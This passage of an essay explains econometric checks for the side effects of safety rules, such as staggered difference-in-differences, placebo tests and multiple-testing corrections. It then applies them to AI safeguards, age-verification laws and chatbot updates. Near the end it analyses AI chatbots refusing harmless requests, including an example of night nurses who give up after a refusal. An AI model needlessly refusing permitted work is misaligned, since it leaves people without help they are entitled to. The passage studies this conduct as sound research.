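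The evidence on companion chatbots in general is better. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched Reddit users who took part in forums about these chatbots with similar users who did not, and compared the two groups using difference-in-differences. Do and colleagues, several of whom worked on that study, report that some kinds of distress increased among the chatbot users. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) presents the findings as a mix of comfort and harm. If chatbots deepen some users' distress, a restriction could hurt those people for a few weeks but help them for years. However, people may also turn to a companion because their lives are getting worse, and matching them on their earlier posts can't fully account for that.

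To measure both the gains and the losses, researchers would need to know how people used the chatbot before a change, then track their sleep, friendships and mental health afterwards. Companies have the usage records, and users could agree to link them to surveys or medical records. Researchers should report results separately for people who were already in trouble, because an average over all users could hide a large benefit to a small group.

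## Checks that separate a real side effect from a false one

Unhappy users post more often, which is a problem mainly for studies of online forums. Most other errors that can produce a false side effect recur across the six cases. Economists have remedies for several of them, but some were developed after the studies they would help correct.

### When early adopters become the comparison group

States raised their car-seat limits and passed helmet laws in different years, so a regression with a baseline for each state and each year can compare a state that is just adopting a law with one that already has it. This distorts the estimate if the law's effect is still growing in the earlier adopter.

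Suppose a law reduces births by 1 per 100 affected families in its first year and by 3 in its second, perhaps because the police take time to enforce it. Nothing else changes.

| State | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (law starts in year 2) | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Late (law starts in year 3) | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Never | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The law's effects are −1 and −3 in the early state and −1 in the late state, an average of −1.67. The usual regression gives −1.0. Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, showed that this regression is a weighted average of all the simple comparisons between two groups and two periods. Here there are four:

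| Comparison | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Early state against never, all years | −2 | 1/3 |
| Late state against never, all years | −1 | 1/3 |
| Early state against late, years 1 and 2 | −1 | 1/6 |
| Late state against early, years 2 and 3 | +1 | 1/6 |

The last result has the wrong sign. Births in the late state fell by 1 when its law began, but births in the early state fell by 2 in the same year because the effect of its law was still growing. Compared with the early state, the late state therefore appears to have had more births because of its law. Without the "never" state, the two remaining comparisons get equal weight and the regression estimates an effect of exactly zero.

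The regression would have been right if the law had reduced births by 1 in every year. Goodman-Bacon showed that interpreting the estimate as causal requires both parallel trends and effects that stay constant over time. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), a survey of this research, describes the assumption of constant effects as often implausible.

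*Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2018) avoids the problem by estimating a separate effect for each group of adopters in each year. Each estimate is the group's change since the last year before its law, minus the change over the same period in states that have not yet adopted one. In the example, this gives −1 and −3 for the early state and −1 for the late one, all correct. The researcher can average these into −1.67, or average them by time since adoption, which would show the effect growing from −1 to −3. The method still needs a state without the law for comparison, so without the "never" state, the researcher could not estimate any effect in year 3.

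The danger is probably greatest for car seats, because nearly every state had a law by 1985. If parents respond more as a law becomes familiar, Nickerson and Solomon's estimate may be too small, though their many baselines make the direction hard to predict. The danger is smaller for bicycle helmet laws, because more than half the states never passed one during the study. The organ-donor estimate relies on only seven changes in the law, so most of its comparison states did not change their laws either.

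Newer methods also leave researchers with choices. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026) re-estimated 80 results from eight papers that had used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, changing settings such as the comparison group and the weights. Most estimates hardly moved, but the largest shifts were more than four standard errors, and three estimates changed sign.

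### Why similar trends before a rule prove little

Many of the studies in the six cases found no significant difference in trends before the rule. This is weaker support for parallel trends than it sounds, because the test can easily miss a difference large enough to create a false effect.

Suppose births in a state are drifting down by 0.3 a year relative to other states, for reasons unrelated to its new law. The standard error of each yearly comparison is 0.15, so a test on the year before the law will detect the drift only about half the time. The drift continues after the law, so the estimate for the following year has the same chance of being statistically significant, even if the law did nothing. The rate of false findings is therefore about 50 percent instead of the intended 5 percent.

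Roth's *Pre-test with Caution* uses this argument to explain results from real studies. He found 70 papers in three economics journals that plotted effects before and after an event, and 12 had the data he needed. For each, he calculated the steady drift that the usual test would detect half the time. In the worst case, a drift of that size would create a bias larger than the paper's estimated effect, and the 95 percent range would contain the true effect only 24 percent of the time. None of the 12 papers discussed how large a drift its data could rule out.

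Passing the test can even make the bias worse. Researchers usually measure every year against the last year before the law. If births are drifting down, the test is most likely to miss the decline when births in that last year happen to be unusually high, which also makes the next year's fall look bigger. In Roth's calculations, this added as much as 103 percent to the bias in the first year after the event and as much as 48 percent to the average bias over all later years. If trends really are parallel, passing the test adds no bias. Requiring papers to pass could still improve published research overall, because it also keeps out some of the worst studies.

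Weekly differences of about 6 percent passed the test for the Italian ban, though they were as large as the ban's estimated effect.

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the pass-or-fail test with a limit on how badly parallel trends could fail after the rule, based on how badly they failed before it. In one version, the researcher finds the largest divergence between consecutive periods before the rule, allows up to M times that divergence in each later period, and recalculates the range for the effect. The "breakdown value" is the M at which the conclusion no longer holds.

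The page for the *HonestDiD* software works through an example from 2014, when many American states extended Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The outcome is the share of poor, childless adults who had health insurance.

| Allowed divergence (M) | 95 percent range for the first-year effect (points) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2.4 to +6.7 |
| 1 | +1.7 to +7.2 |
| 1.5 | +0.9 to +8.0 |
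| 2 | −0.1 to +8.8 |

The range first includes zero at about M = 2, so diverging trends could account for the whole rise in coverage only if they diverged about twice as much in 2014 as in the worst earlier year. Another version of the check assumes that any earlier drift roughly continues and limits how sharply its slope can change.

A rough calculation for the Italian ban gives a much lower breakdown value. In Bonabi and colleagues' weekly estimates, the largest week-to-week change before the ban was 5.3 points. If trends could diverge by that much in each week of the ban, the gap could reach 5.3 points in the first week and 21.2 in the fourth, an average of 13.25. Productivity during the ban averaged 4.7 points below its level in the last week before the ban, so the breakdown value is 4.7/13.25, or about 0.35. Unlike this calculation, the full method would allow for sampling error, which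 probably inflates the 5.3 points but also makes the 4.7 less certain.

### Invented laws with significant effects

Even if trends are parallel on average, a study can go wrong by understating its uncertainty. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, showed this with made-up laws. They took survey data on American women's wages from 1979 to 1999, picked 25 states at random, and pretended they had passed a law in a random year between 1985 and 1995. They repeated this hundreds of times. The usual method should have found a significant effect for about 5 percent of the made-up laws, but it found one for up to 45 percent, and for 67.5 percent when they treated each woman's wage as independent of the others.

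This happened because a state with wages above or below its own baseline one year usually stayed that way the next, and a law stays in force once it has passed. If wages happen to be high for the decade after a state's invented law, the law appears to have worked, and the usual calculation counts the ten years as ten separate pieces of evidence. When Bertrand and colleagues switched their invented laws on and off at random, the rate of false findings fell to 5 percent.

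They tried several corrections. The simplest reduces each state's data to one average before the law and one after. Another, called clustering, keeps the yearly data but allows for any correlation between years within a state. They also added a true effect of 2 percent to the wages to see how often each method would find it.

| Method | False findings, 50 states | False findings, 10 states | True effect found, 50 states | True effect found, 10 states |
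|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 49% | 44% | 66% | 51% |
| Clustering by state | 6% | 8% | 27% | 12% |
| One average before, one after | 5% | 5% | 16% | 7% |

The corrections remove most false findings, but they also cause studies to miss most real effects. With ten states, comparing before-and-after averages detects a real 2 percent effect hardly more often than it finds an effect where none exists. A study with few affected places can therefore estimate its uncertainty correctly and still have little chance of finding a side effect.

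The surveys and records in the six cases cover millions of people, but a rule often affected very few places. Italy is one country, Soriano is one Uruguayan department, and a Replika update is one event however many posts follow it. Data on 88,022 programmers can show precisely that Italians did less during the ban, but not whether a country's output often changes by that much in a month.

Bertrand and colleagues also suggested testing a real law by estimating the effects of many invented laws and checking whether the real law's effect is unusually large by comparison. They found that this works for any number of states, but having few places to compare limits the strength of the evidence. Even if the ban had no effect, Italy would have a one in four chance of changing more than France, Spain and Austria. Using other months as well could give stronger evidence.

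When a rule affects only one place, the reliability of the estimated side effect depends heavily on which place it is. *An Evaluation of Difference-in-Differences Methods Using Placebo Event Studies* (Coglianese and Fang, 2026) compared 13 methods using more than 134,000 invented events in American states. No method was always best. Synthetic controls and related methods sometimes did much better than the usual regression and sometimes much worse, apparently because flexible methods can fit chance patterns in the data from before the event. Which state had the invented event mattered at least as much as the method. Estimates were more stable for large, varied states such as Texas and Ohio than for unusual ones such as Nevada and Hawaii, which are less like the rest of the country. Coglianese and Fang advise researchers to run such tests on their own data before trusting any method.

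### What a placebo test can rule out

*Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, 2023) classifies placebo tests by whether the researcher changes the population, the outcome or the treatment. Using a false date is one way to change the treatment. Each kind of test can expose a different error.

| What changes | Example from the six cases | Can expose | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
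| Group | Women with two children, only one of them bound by the car-seat law | Events that affected everyone in the place | Events that affected only the families the law covers |
| Outcome | Donors who died of causes other than motor accidents | A general change in organ donation | A change specific to motor accidents |
| Date | The same week a year before the Italian ban | Seasonal patterns and earlier drift | Another event at the same time as the rule |

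Epidemiologists call these tests negative controls. In a classic example, flu vaccines seemed to keep many elderly people out of hospital. According to *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness*, researchers found that vaccinated people had almost the same advantage before the flu season, when the vaccine could not have been helping them. Healthier people had presumably been more likely to get vaccinated.

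The test worked because good health would reduce hospital visits in any season. *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper that follows a framework by Marc Lipsitch and colleagues, states the general condition that the placebo must be subject to the same hidden influence as the main result. It also advises researchers to state in advance which influence they suspect and in which direction it would push the estimate. Carpenter and Stehr's finding that bicycle helmet laws did not affect smoking meets this condition only in part. The finding is evidence against a general change in how teenagers behaved or answered surveys, but it does not rule out a new craze for scooters, which could reduce cycling without affecting smoking.

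A failed placebo test does not always invalidate the main result. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's limits, points out that measurement errors can produce a false association in the placebo alone. The shared baselines for children's ages may have done this in the car-seat results for women without a car. The paper also notes that two opposite biases can cancel out, so a placebo result of zero can be falsely reassuring.

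Eggers and colleagues warn that a placebo test is informative only under extra assumptions, which can be strong. Sometimes similar assumptions would let the researcher correct the main estimate, as the triple difference does, instead of only testing it.

Many placebo tests are also too imprecise to be reassuring. A significant main result and a non-significant placebo may not differ significantly, so researchers should test the difference directly. Nickerson and Solomon estimated an effect of −0.73 points for two-child women when the law covered both children, and −0.28 for one-child women when it covered their only child. If the two estimates are independent, the difference of −0.45 has a 95 percent range of about −0.97 to +0.07, so this placebo does not clearly separate the two groups. The comparison with women who had two children but only one covered by the law separates the groups much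 more clearly, with a difference of −0.91 and a range of about −1.29 to −0.53.

### A television show and ten albums

Two recent disputes show how these checks can undo a finding that looks convincing. Both findings concern unintended or unexpected effects on outcomes that official records happened to cover, though neither involves a safety rule.

In 2009 MTV began broadcasting *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series about teenage mothers. Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine concluded that it had substantially reduced teenage births. The show reached the whole country at once, so they compared areas where many people already watched MTV with areas where few did. Economists used the same kind of exposure design to study OxyContin.

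Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2020) re-examined the result in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*. When they let birth trends differ according to an area's earlier unemployment rate or racial and ethnic make-up, the effect disappeared. When they extended the data further back, they found an "effect" long before the show aired. This placebo result is more damaging because a programme can't reduce births before anyone has seen it, whereas extra trends can absorb part of a real effect along with a false one. Kearney and Levine have published a reply, and other economists have examined both sides.

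Places with high exposure usually differ in other ways, so any exposure design is open to the objection that those differences caused the result. The OxyContin study is less vulnerable to this objection than the MTV study, because heroin deaths rose abruptly and because misuse of OxyContin specifically, rather than of painkillers in general, predicted the rise.

The newer dispute is about music streaming and road deaths. In *Smartphones, Online Music Streaming, and Traffic Fatalities* (2026), Patel, Worsham and colleagues studied the ten albums with the most streams on their release days between 2017 and 2022. American road deaths averaged 139.1 on those days and 120.9 on nearby days, a difference of 15 percent. They suggested that streaming the music on phones distracted drivers.

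*Did Taylor Swift kill a bunch of people?* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, gives the main results of the statistician Gaurav Sood's repeat of the analysis. For the original albums, he found a similar rise in road deaths, 22.8 in one version, with a standard error of 4.9. For seven other major albums, the average rise was 1.4 deaths. He describes these seven as releases from 2023 and 2024, although SZA's *SOS* came out in December 2022. Taylor Swift's *The Tortured Poets Department* had 313 million streams, the most of any album he examined, but road deaths that day were 2 lower than expected.

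The non-significant result alone is weak evidence because it covers only seven days of road deaths. But the two averages differ by 21.4 deaths. If deaths vary equally from one release day to the next in both groups, the standard error of that difference is about 7.6, so a difference this large would seldom arise by chance. This is good evidence that the original estimate was too high, at least as a guide to later albums.

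Sood's other objections are less persuasive. He says one album, *Her Loss* by Drake and 21 Savage, dominates the result because it accounts for 34 percent of the total. Without it, the average effect would still be about three quarters of the original. He also found that albums with more streams did not have more deaths, but the correlation was −0.18, which is close to zero for so few albums. Finally, he criticises the comparison for including days after a release, but if the distraction lasted beyond the first day, including them would make the estimate too small.

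Albums usually come out on Fridays, when more people die on the roads, so the analysis would have to adjust for the day of the week. A reader quoted on the blog thought the comparison handled this because it included other Fridays in the ten days on either side, but a plain average would not be enough, since only two of those twenty days are Fridays.

### Looking at a hundred outcomes

The album result may have been partly luck, and chance findings become more likely as a researcher makes more comparisons. This is a particular concern in studies of side effects, because a researcher who doesn't know what a rule might have changed has reason to test many outcomes.

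Suppose a researcher tests 100 outcomes and a rule affects 5 of them. Each test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent chance of a false finding when there is no effect. The researcher should expect 5 × 0.80 = 4 true findings and 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 false ones. More than half of the significant results would be false, even though every test was done correctly.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, so with 100 tests each p-value must be below 0.05 percent. This almost eliminates false findings, but it also misses most real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of findings that are false. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with k/100 times the chosen share. With a share of 10 percent, the limits are 0.001, 0.002,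 0.003 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0018 and 0.0060, the first two pass and the third doesn't. The researcher keeps every result up to the last one that passes.

| Method | Expected true findings | Expected false findings |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.0 | 4.75 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10 percent share | about 2.0 | about 0.2 |
| Bonferroni | about 1.2 | about 0.05 |
| No correction, then a retest on new data | 3.2 | 0.24 |

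The last row assumes that the researcher can test the significant results again on an equally large set of new data. Retesting keeps more of the real effects than either correction, which is a good reason to look for another state or country with a similar rule. Splitting the existing data in half is a poor substitute. Each half would have only about a 50 percent chance of detecting a real effect, so about 1.3 of the 5 real effects would pass both tests.

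These corrections work only if readers know how many tests there were. In Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2023 study of the ChatGPT ban, one of eight results for the first two days was significant. If the eight were independent and the ban had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in three.

The number of outcomes tested is harder to know when different teams study the same rule. In *Reusing Natural Experiments*, Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2023) argue that each new outcome adds to the same multiple-testing problem, even if every team tests only one. They examined state laws on corporate takeovers and a trial that relaxed limits on short selling, both of which financial economists had used many times as natural experiments. After correcting for the number of outcomes, they concluded that many of the published results may be false. Reuse also makes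 other side effects harder to rule out. If a takeover law changed how companies invest, a researcher who uses it to study wages can no longer assume that it affected wages directly.

Selective reporting leads to more false positives, because nobody can correct for unreported tests. In *Methods Matter*, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020) checked more than 21,000 tests from 25 leading economics journals for signs that researchers or editors had favoured significant results. Difference-in-differences studies showed more of these signs than randomised trials, but fewer than studies using instrumental variables, another method for natural experiments.

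With placebo tests, researchers are tempted to hide significant results rather than seek them, because a significant placebo result casts doubt on their main finding. Dreber, Johannesson and Yang call this "null hacking", and they found fewer significant placebo results in top economics journals than chance alone would produce. Successful placebo tests are therefore more convincing if the researchers published the list of tests before they saw the data.

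### How the six cases did

No case passed every check, but researchers could not always have run the missing ones. The 2010 helmet studies, for example, came out years before the methods for correcting the bias that staggered adoption can cause. The table lists the three main helmet findings separately because their evidence differs so much.

| Case | Passed | Failed or doubtful | Not run |
|---|---|---|---|
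| Car seats and births | Almost no effect on women with two children but only one bound | Large positive effects for women without a car or a man; imprecise result for one-child women | Separate children's-age baselines for car owners and others; a test for a sudden change at the exact age limit |
| Bicycle helmets and cycling | No fall in cycling in the two years before a law; no consistent effect on smoking or drinking | Triple difference not significant without California | Newer methods for staggered adoption |
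| Motorcycle helmets and theft | Similar falls in other countries at other dates | No proper comparison group | Separate figures for slow mopeds, which the law covered later |
| Motorcycle helmets and organ donors | Almost no effect on female donors or donors who died of other causes | Only seven changes in the law; not significant for both sexes together after subtracting other accidents | Newer methods for staggered adoption |
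| OxyContin and heroin deaths | No sign of earlier divergence; similar result without Florida; no link to general painkiller misuse | Cocaine deaths no longer a valid placebo by 2017; effect on total deaths uncertain before then | Breakdown value for parallel trends |
| Laboratory rules and research | No sign of earlier divergence; no significant fall at other universities | Losses below about 12 percent still possible | An estimate without the control for recent articles |
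| ChatGPT ban and programming | No effect on actions for which ChatGPT is little use | Significant "effect" a week before the ban; estimates sensitive to holidays and baseline | A comparison of programmers who had used ChatGPT with those who had not |
| Chatbot changes and distress | No similar rise in negative Replika posts a year earlier or after another update | Posts from a self-selected group; sample limited to disruptive changes | A survey of randomly chosen users that began before a change |

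## When these methods can be used on AI safety measures

Placebo tests and the other checks help only when there is a fair comparison to check, and many AI safety measures don't allow one. For a fair comparison, the measure must start on a known date, for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. Nothing else that affects that outcome may change at the same time, and some comparable people must not be subject to the measure. Researchers must be able to see who is subject to it, and someone other than the developer should record the outcome. The effect must also appear before the developer's next change.

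American laws that make pornography websites check their visitors' ages come closest to meeting all of these conditions. They are recent safety rules for software, though not for AI. They took effect at different times in different states, and they resemble the age limits that some chatbot companies have adopted.

### Age checks on pornography websites

Louisiana's age verification law for pornography sites took effect in January 2023. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (Liu and Scheffler, 2026) counted 25 states with such laws three years later. Pornhub, the largest site, checks ages in Louisiana but has blocked everyone, including adults, in almost every other state with a law. XVideos, a rival based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws.

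*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used a form of synthetic control to compare Google searches in states with and without an age-verification law. Over the first three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51 percent, while searches for XVideos rose by 48.1 percent and searches for VPNs by 23.6 percent. The researchers had published their hypotheses before the main analysis, though after looking at data from Louisiana. Their preprint, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), repeated the analysis with other reasonable choices, and the 3,200 resulting estimates agreed with the hypotheses.

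Each of these percentages compares searches for one term with an estimate of what they would have been without the law. Because the percentages are of different totals, they can't be added or subtracted, and they don't show that half of Pornhub's visitors moved to XVideos. Google also assigns a search to a state by its IP address, which a VPN changes. Suppose two states each produce 100 searches for Pornhub, and after one of them passes a law, 10 of its searches go through a VPN that places them in the other. Google records 90 and 110, so searches appear to have fallen by 20 relative to the comparison state, although the total hasn't changed.

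Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided this problem with browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 Americans, whose home location the panel company knew regardless of their IP address. They used a "stacked" difference-in-differences, a design meant to keep states that already have a law out of the comparison group. They estimated what became of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 adult sites:

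| What happened after the sites blocked access | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that ignored the law | 50 |
| Continued on blocked sites through a VPN | 30 |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

Time on the sites that complied fell by 40 percent, from 50 hours to 30, and time on the sites that didn't comply rose by 20 percent, from 50 hours to 60. Both changes are smaller than those in the search data, though the two studies cover different sites and measure different things.

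The panel leaves out private browsing, and 87 percent of its devices are desktop computers. More importantly, everyone in it is an adult. The laws were meant to stop children from seeing pornography, and neither study could measure whether they did, so researchers, unusually, know more about the laws' side effects than about their intended effect. Brown and colleagues think the results for people aged 18 to 24 are a useful guide to teenagers, but a 13-year-old may find it harder to pay for a VPN.

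### Dates and what triggers them

Even the start date of a state law can be uncertain. Lang and colleagues' preprint gives 31 July 2023 for Arkansas, while Liu and Scheffler give 1 July, and the two papers also disagree about Texas and Nebraska. A court put the Texas law on hold, and searches for Pornhub fell sharply only months later, when the law was in force and the site left the state. If a law began 30 days later than a researcher assumed, averaging over the first 12 weeks would make a true fall of 51 percent look like about 33 percent. Ford (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws*, counted from the week in which Pornhub blocked each state, which is probably better because visitors react to the block rather than the statute.

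Chatbot developers do not always announce their changes, so researchers may have to find the dates themselves. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days, starting on 13 September 2026. The five were a Mistral chatbot, Google's Gemini, and three versions or settings of Anthropic's Claude. Each had to rate 40 actions by American presidents from −5 to +5, give its confidence from 1 to 5 and add a short comment.

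Mistral's answers changed abruptly on 27 September. Its average confidence was 4.05 before that day and 2.92 from then on, and its comments became almost three times as long. On both measures, every later day fell outside the range of the earlier days. The main sign of the change in the interface was a new name for the incognito mode. Mistral had moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its service, and does not state which model runs it. This was a product change, not a safety measure, but the same daily questioning could show when a new filter was introduced.

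Researchers need to know why a rule took effect on a particular date, as well as the date itself. Louisiana passed its law in June 2022 to begin the following January, so a brief surge in searches could not have determined when it started. But developers often add a safeguard soon after an incident. Suppose a chatbot normally gets 100 complaints a week, a scandal pushes that to 300, and complaints would fall back to 120 within a month anyway. A filter introduced at the peak will seem to cut complaints by 60 percent even if it does nothing.

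Labour economists call a similar problem "Ashenfelter's dip". People's earnings often fall just before they join a job-training scheme, so some of their later recovery would have happened without the training. In the same way, if a scandal drives users away for a few weeks, their return can be mistaken for a beneficial side effect of a filter introduced after the scandal. The safest outcomes to study are those that the incident behind the safety measure would not have changed.

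### Safeguards that arrive with a new model

In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest on the company's scale, and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers can use its full abilities. The public never had Astra without this restriction, so a before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the restriction with the effect of a more capable model. Security researchers could get more done in October than in August even if Astra's refusals were slowing their work considerably.

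The restriction will be easier to study if OpenAI loosens it. The company plans to give more organisations access with less restrictive safeguards, and each expansion would change the rule while leaving the model the same.

Separating causes is harder still when several companies contribute to one product. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a workplace mental-health chatbot in which the message "I'm feeling overwhelmed" passes through a database, a crisis-detection service and a language model, and results in a formal report about the employee. Different companies may run these parts, and each typically sees only its own. If one company adjusts the crisis detector in the same week that another updates the model, neither can tell from its own records which change caused any rise in reports.

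### Finding people the measure does not touch

Comparing users at Astra's two levels of access could mislead, because OpenAI chose who got the higher one. It presumably chose skilled security teams, which would have found more software flaws than other users anyway. A fairer comparison would be between organisations admitted early and similar ones admitted later, provided that the most capable did not go first. If OpenAI scored its applicants, researchers could also compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it. Both designs need OpenAI's lists. They would also understate how much a refusal harms anyone with no alternative, because many of the organisations that Astra refuses can use another company's model or one they run themselves.

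State laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, have staggered start dates. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's is due to follow on 1 January 2027. Developers generally sell the same model in every state, so if California's law made a developer more cautious, people in New York and in states with no such law would notice it a year before New York's law began. A comparison of Californians with New Yorkers in 2026 would then find almost nothing, however large the effect was. Researchers could instead compare large developers with smaller ones, because both laws are aimed mainly at large ones. But the large group would contain only a handful of companies, and in Bertrand and colleagues' tests with ten states, the methods that avoided false findings also missed most real effects.

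A company's own rules sometimes create an unaffected comparison group. Google keeps sexually explicit material out of AI Overviews, the summaries it places above its search results, although ordinary search still lists it. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, used this policy to study 105,012 Reddit communities. After Google extended the summaries to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in general communities rose by 12.0 percent relative to adult ones. American users had already had the summaries for three months, which would tend to make the estimate too small. State age-verification laws could also have affected the adult communities in those years, and Zhang and colleagues checked for this in an appendix.

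The study was about the summaries, but the same figure also gives a rough estimate of a side effect of Google's content policy. If the summaries would have helped adult communities as much as general ones, the policy left adult communities with about 11 percent fewer comments than they would otherwise have had (1 − 1/1.12). That assumption is quite uncertain, because people may look for adult communities in other ways.

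Other chatbots can be a poor comparison group for a change to one of them, because they may be changing too. In Vasilyev's data, the average size of Mistral's ratings, ignoring whether they were positive or negative, fell from 3.20 to 2.50. Over the same two periods, the same measure rose by about 0.28 for one Claude configuration. The rise was due to five days in mid-September when that configuration gave unusually mild ratings, for reasons Vasilyev could not find, and not to a new trend. A difference-in-differences using that configuration as the only comparison would put Mistral's change at −0.98 instead of −0.70.

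Mistral's users would have been a better source of comparisons. The company moved accounts to the new service in phases from 14 September. If the order had nothing to do with who the users were, researchers could measure how the change affected users' work or their trust in the answers by comparing people who moved early with people still waiting. Vasilyev had one account and measured only what the chatbots answered. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they don't know when each user moved.

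### What happens to people who are refused

Tests of needless refusals have a similar limitation. The testers write harmless requests that look dangerous, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer program, and count how many of them a model refuses. They can give the same list to two models, or to one model before and after an update, so these tests are good at detecting that a safeguard has become too broad. But they don't show how often real people make such requests or what happens to those people after a refusal.

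Suppose two chatbots each refuse 50 of 1,000 harmless requests. The first one's users are mostly students, who rephrase the question and get an answer a minute later. The second one's users include night nurses asking about drug doses, and in 5 of the 50 cases the nurse gives up and guesses. Both chatbots get the same score if only refusals are counted. A study of side effects would need something like Brown and colleagues' table, showing how many refused people rephrased, switched to another chatbot, looked elsewhere or gave up, and how giving up affected them. Some refused people might be better off, for example if the refusal sends them to a doctor.

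Researchers outside AI companies can observe only part of how people use chatbots. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) used browsing records for 1.18 million desktop users in 2022 and 2023. The records show that someone visited ChatGPT, but not what they asked or whether it refused. Only 2,041 people in the panel were active throughout the study year and met the paper's definition of a regular chatbot user. A safeguard that affected 1 percent of them would affect about 20 people. Chatbots are far more popular now, so a new panel would include more regular users, but a safeguard against a rare kind of request would still affect few of them.

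To measure exposure to a safeguard, as earlier surveys did for OxyContin, researchers would need records of what each person had used the chatbot for, which the developer holds. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outside auditors need "deep, secure access to non-public information", including a model's internals, records of company decisions and interviews with staff. They report that developers can currently strongly influence when such assessments happen, what they cover and what gets published.

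The proposal is about whether AI systems are safe, and it lists four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It omits how safeguards affect the people they block, so an auditor could follow the plan and confirm that a filter works without checking whom it blocks. To study side effects, auditors would also need a dated log of changes to safeguards, a record of which accounts each change applied to, and counts of refusals.

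Outcome data should come from outside the developer where possible. People who stop using a chatbot disappear from its developer's data, and they may be the ones a safeguard affected most. A developer that holds all the outcome data can also choose what to publish. Zhang and colleagues avoided both problems by counting comments in a public archive of Reddit, though an archive can't show why someone stopped commenting.

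### Effects slower than the next update

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found in 2026 that models spend a median of seven weeks at the top of its capability index. Being overtaken doesn't itself change a model, but people may switch to the new leader, and the overtaken model's developer will probably respond with an update. Smaller changes are more frequent. Vasilyev found three in a month among only five configurations.

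Some side effects appear quickly enough to measure in that time. More than half of the extra VPN searches that Lang and colleagues found over three months came in the first month. Others are much slower. Padilla and colleagues found that people who started using chatbots gradually reduced their web searches, and that the reduction passed 20 percent only after about 20 weeks. If a safeguard changed habits at the same pace, a seven-week study would miss much of the effect. It also could not detect a change in what students learn over a school year.

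A later change to the product can also remove the effect a study measured. Zhang and colleagues found that Google's summaries had increased comments most in communities where people share opinions and experiences. Less than a year later, Google introduced AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions on the search page, and those communities largely lost their advantage. An estimate from before AI Mode was still correct for that period, but it would have been a poor guide to policy afterwards. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that they expire automatically when the conditions behind them change. Estimates of side effects should expire in the same way, and the dates and model versions they cover should be stated beside the result.

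### Randomised staged releases

Developers could avoid many of these problems by choosing at random which accounts get a safeguard first. Suppose a company applies a new filter to a random 10 percent of accounts for eight weeks, otherwise treats the two groups the same, and then extends the filter to everyone. The groups should be alike on average at the start, so researchers don't need to assume parallel trends. They also know when the filter was introduced and which accounts it affected. A scandal or a public holiday during the eight weeks will affect both groups. Surveys should include people who leave and count them in their assigned group. With Italy's ChatGPT ban, researchers had only one country that lost access, and they still disagree about whether beginners gained or lost.

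Even with random assignment, someone in the filtered group can borrow a friend's account or move to another chatbot. The comparison also ends when everyone has the filter, so slow effects remain hard to see unless the company keeps a small group without it.

A company can't justify keeping a group of users without a filter if it has good reason to think that the filter prevents suicides or terrorist attacks. But it is often unsure whether a stricter setting is better than a looser one, and then a randomised trial is easier to defend than applying a guess to everyone. If a safeguard has proved too strict, the company can also relax it for different groups of users in a random order.

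The remaining weakness of randomized trials is that developers could withhold unwelcome results, and outsiders would not know how many trials had gone unpublished. A company could reduce suspicion by registering each trial in advance, along with the outcomes it will measure, and by letting an outside group hold the survey data. Natural experiments would still be necessary for studying laws, which legislatures seldom introduce at random, and companies that refuse to publish.

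### The catastrophe that did not happen

For some safeguards, even a perfect trial could estimate only part of what matters. Nickerson and Solomon could compare the births that car-seat laws prevented with an estimate of the deaths they prevented, because children die in crashes every year. The restriction on Astra is partly meant to prevent an attack so large that there may be no past cases from which to estimate that benefit.

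Suppose that without a safeguard there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses a model to cause a catastrophe, and that the safeguard halves this chance. The probability of ten years with no catastrophe is 99.0 percent without the safeguard and 99.5 percent with it. Ten years with no catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the safeguard works, and an eight-week randomised release would provide even less.

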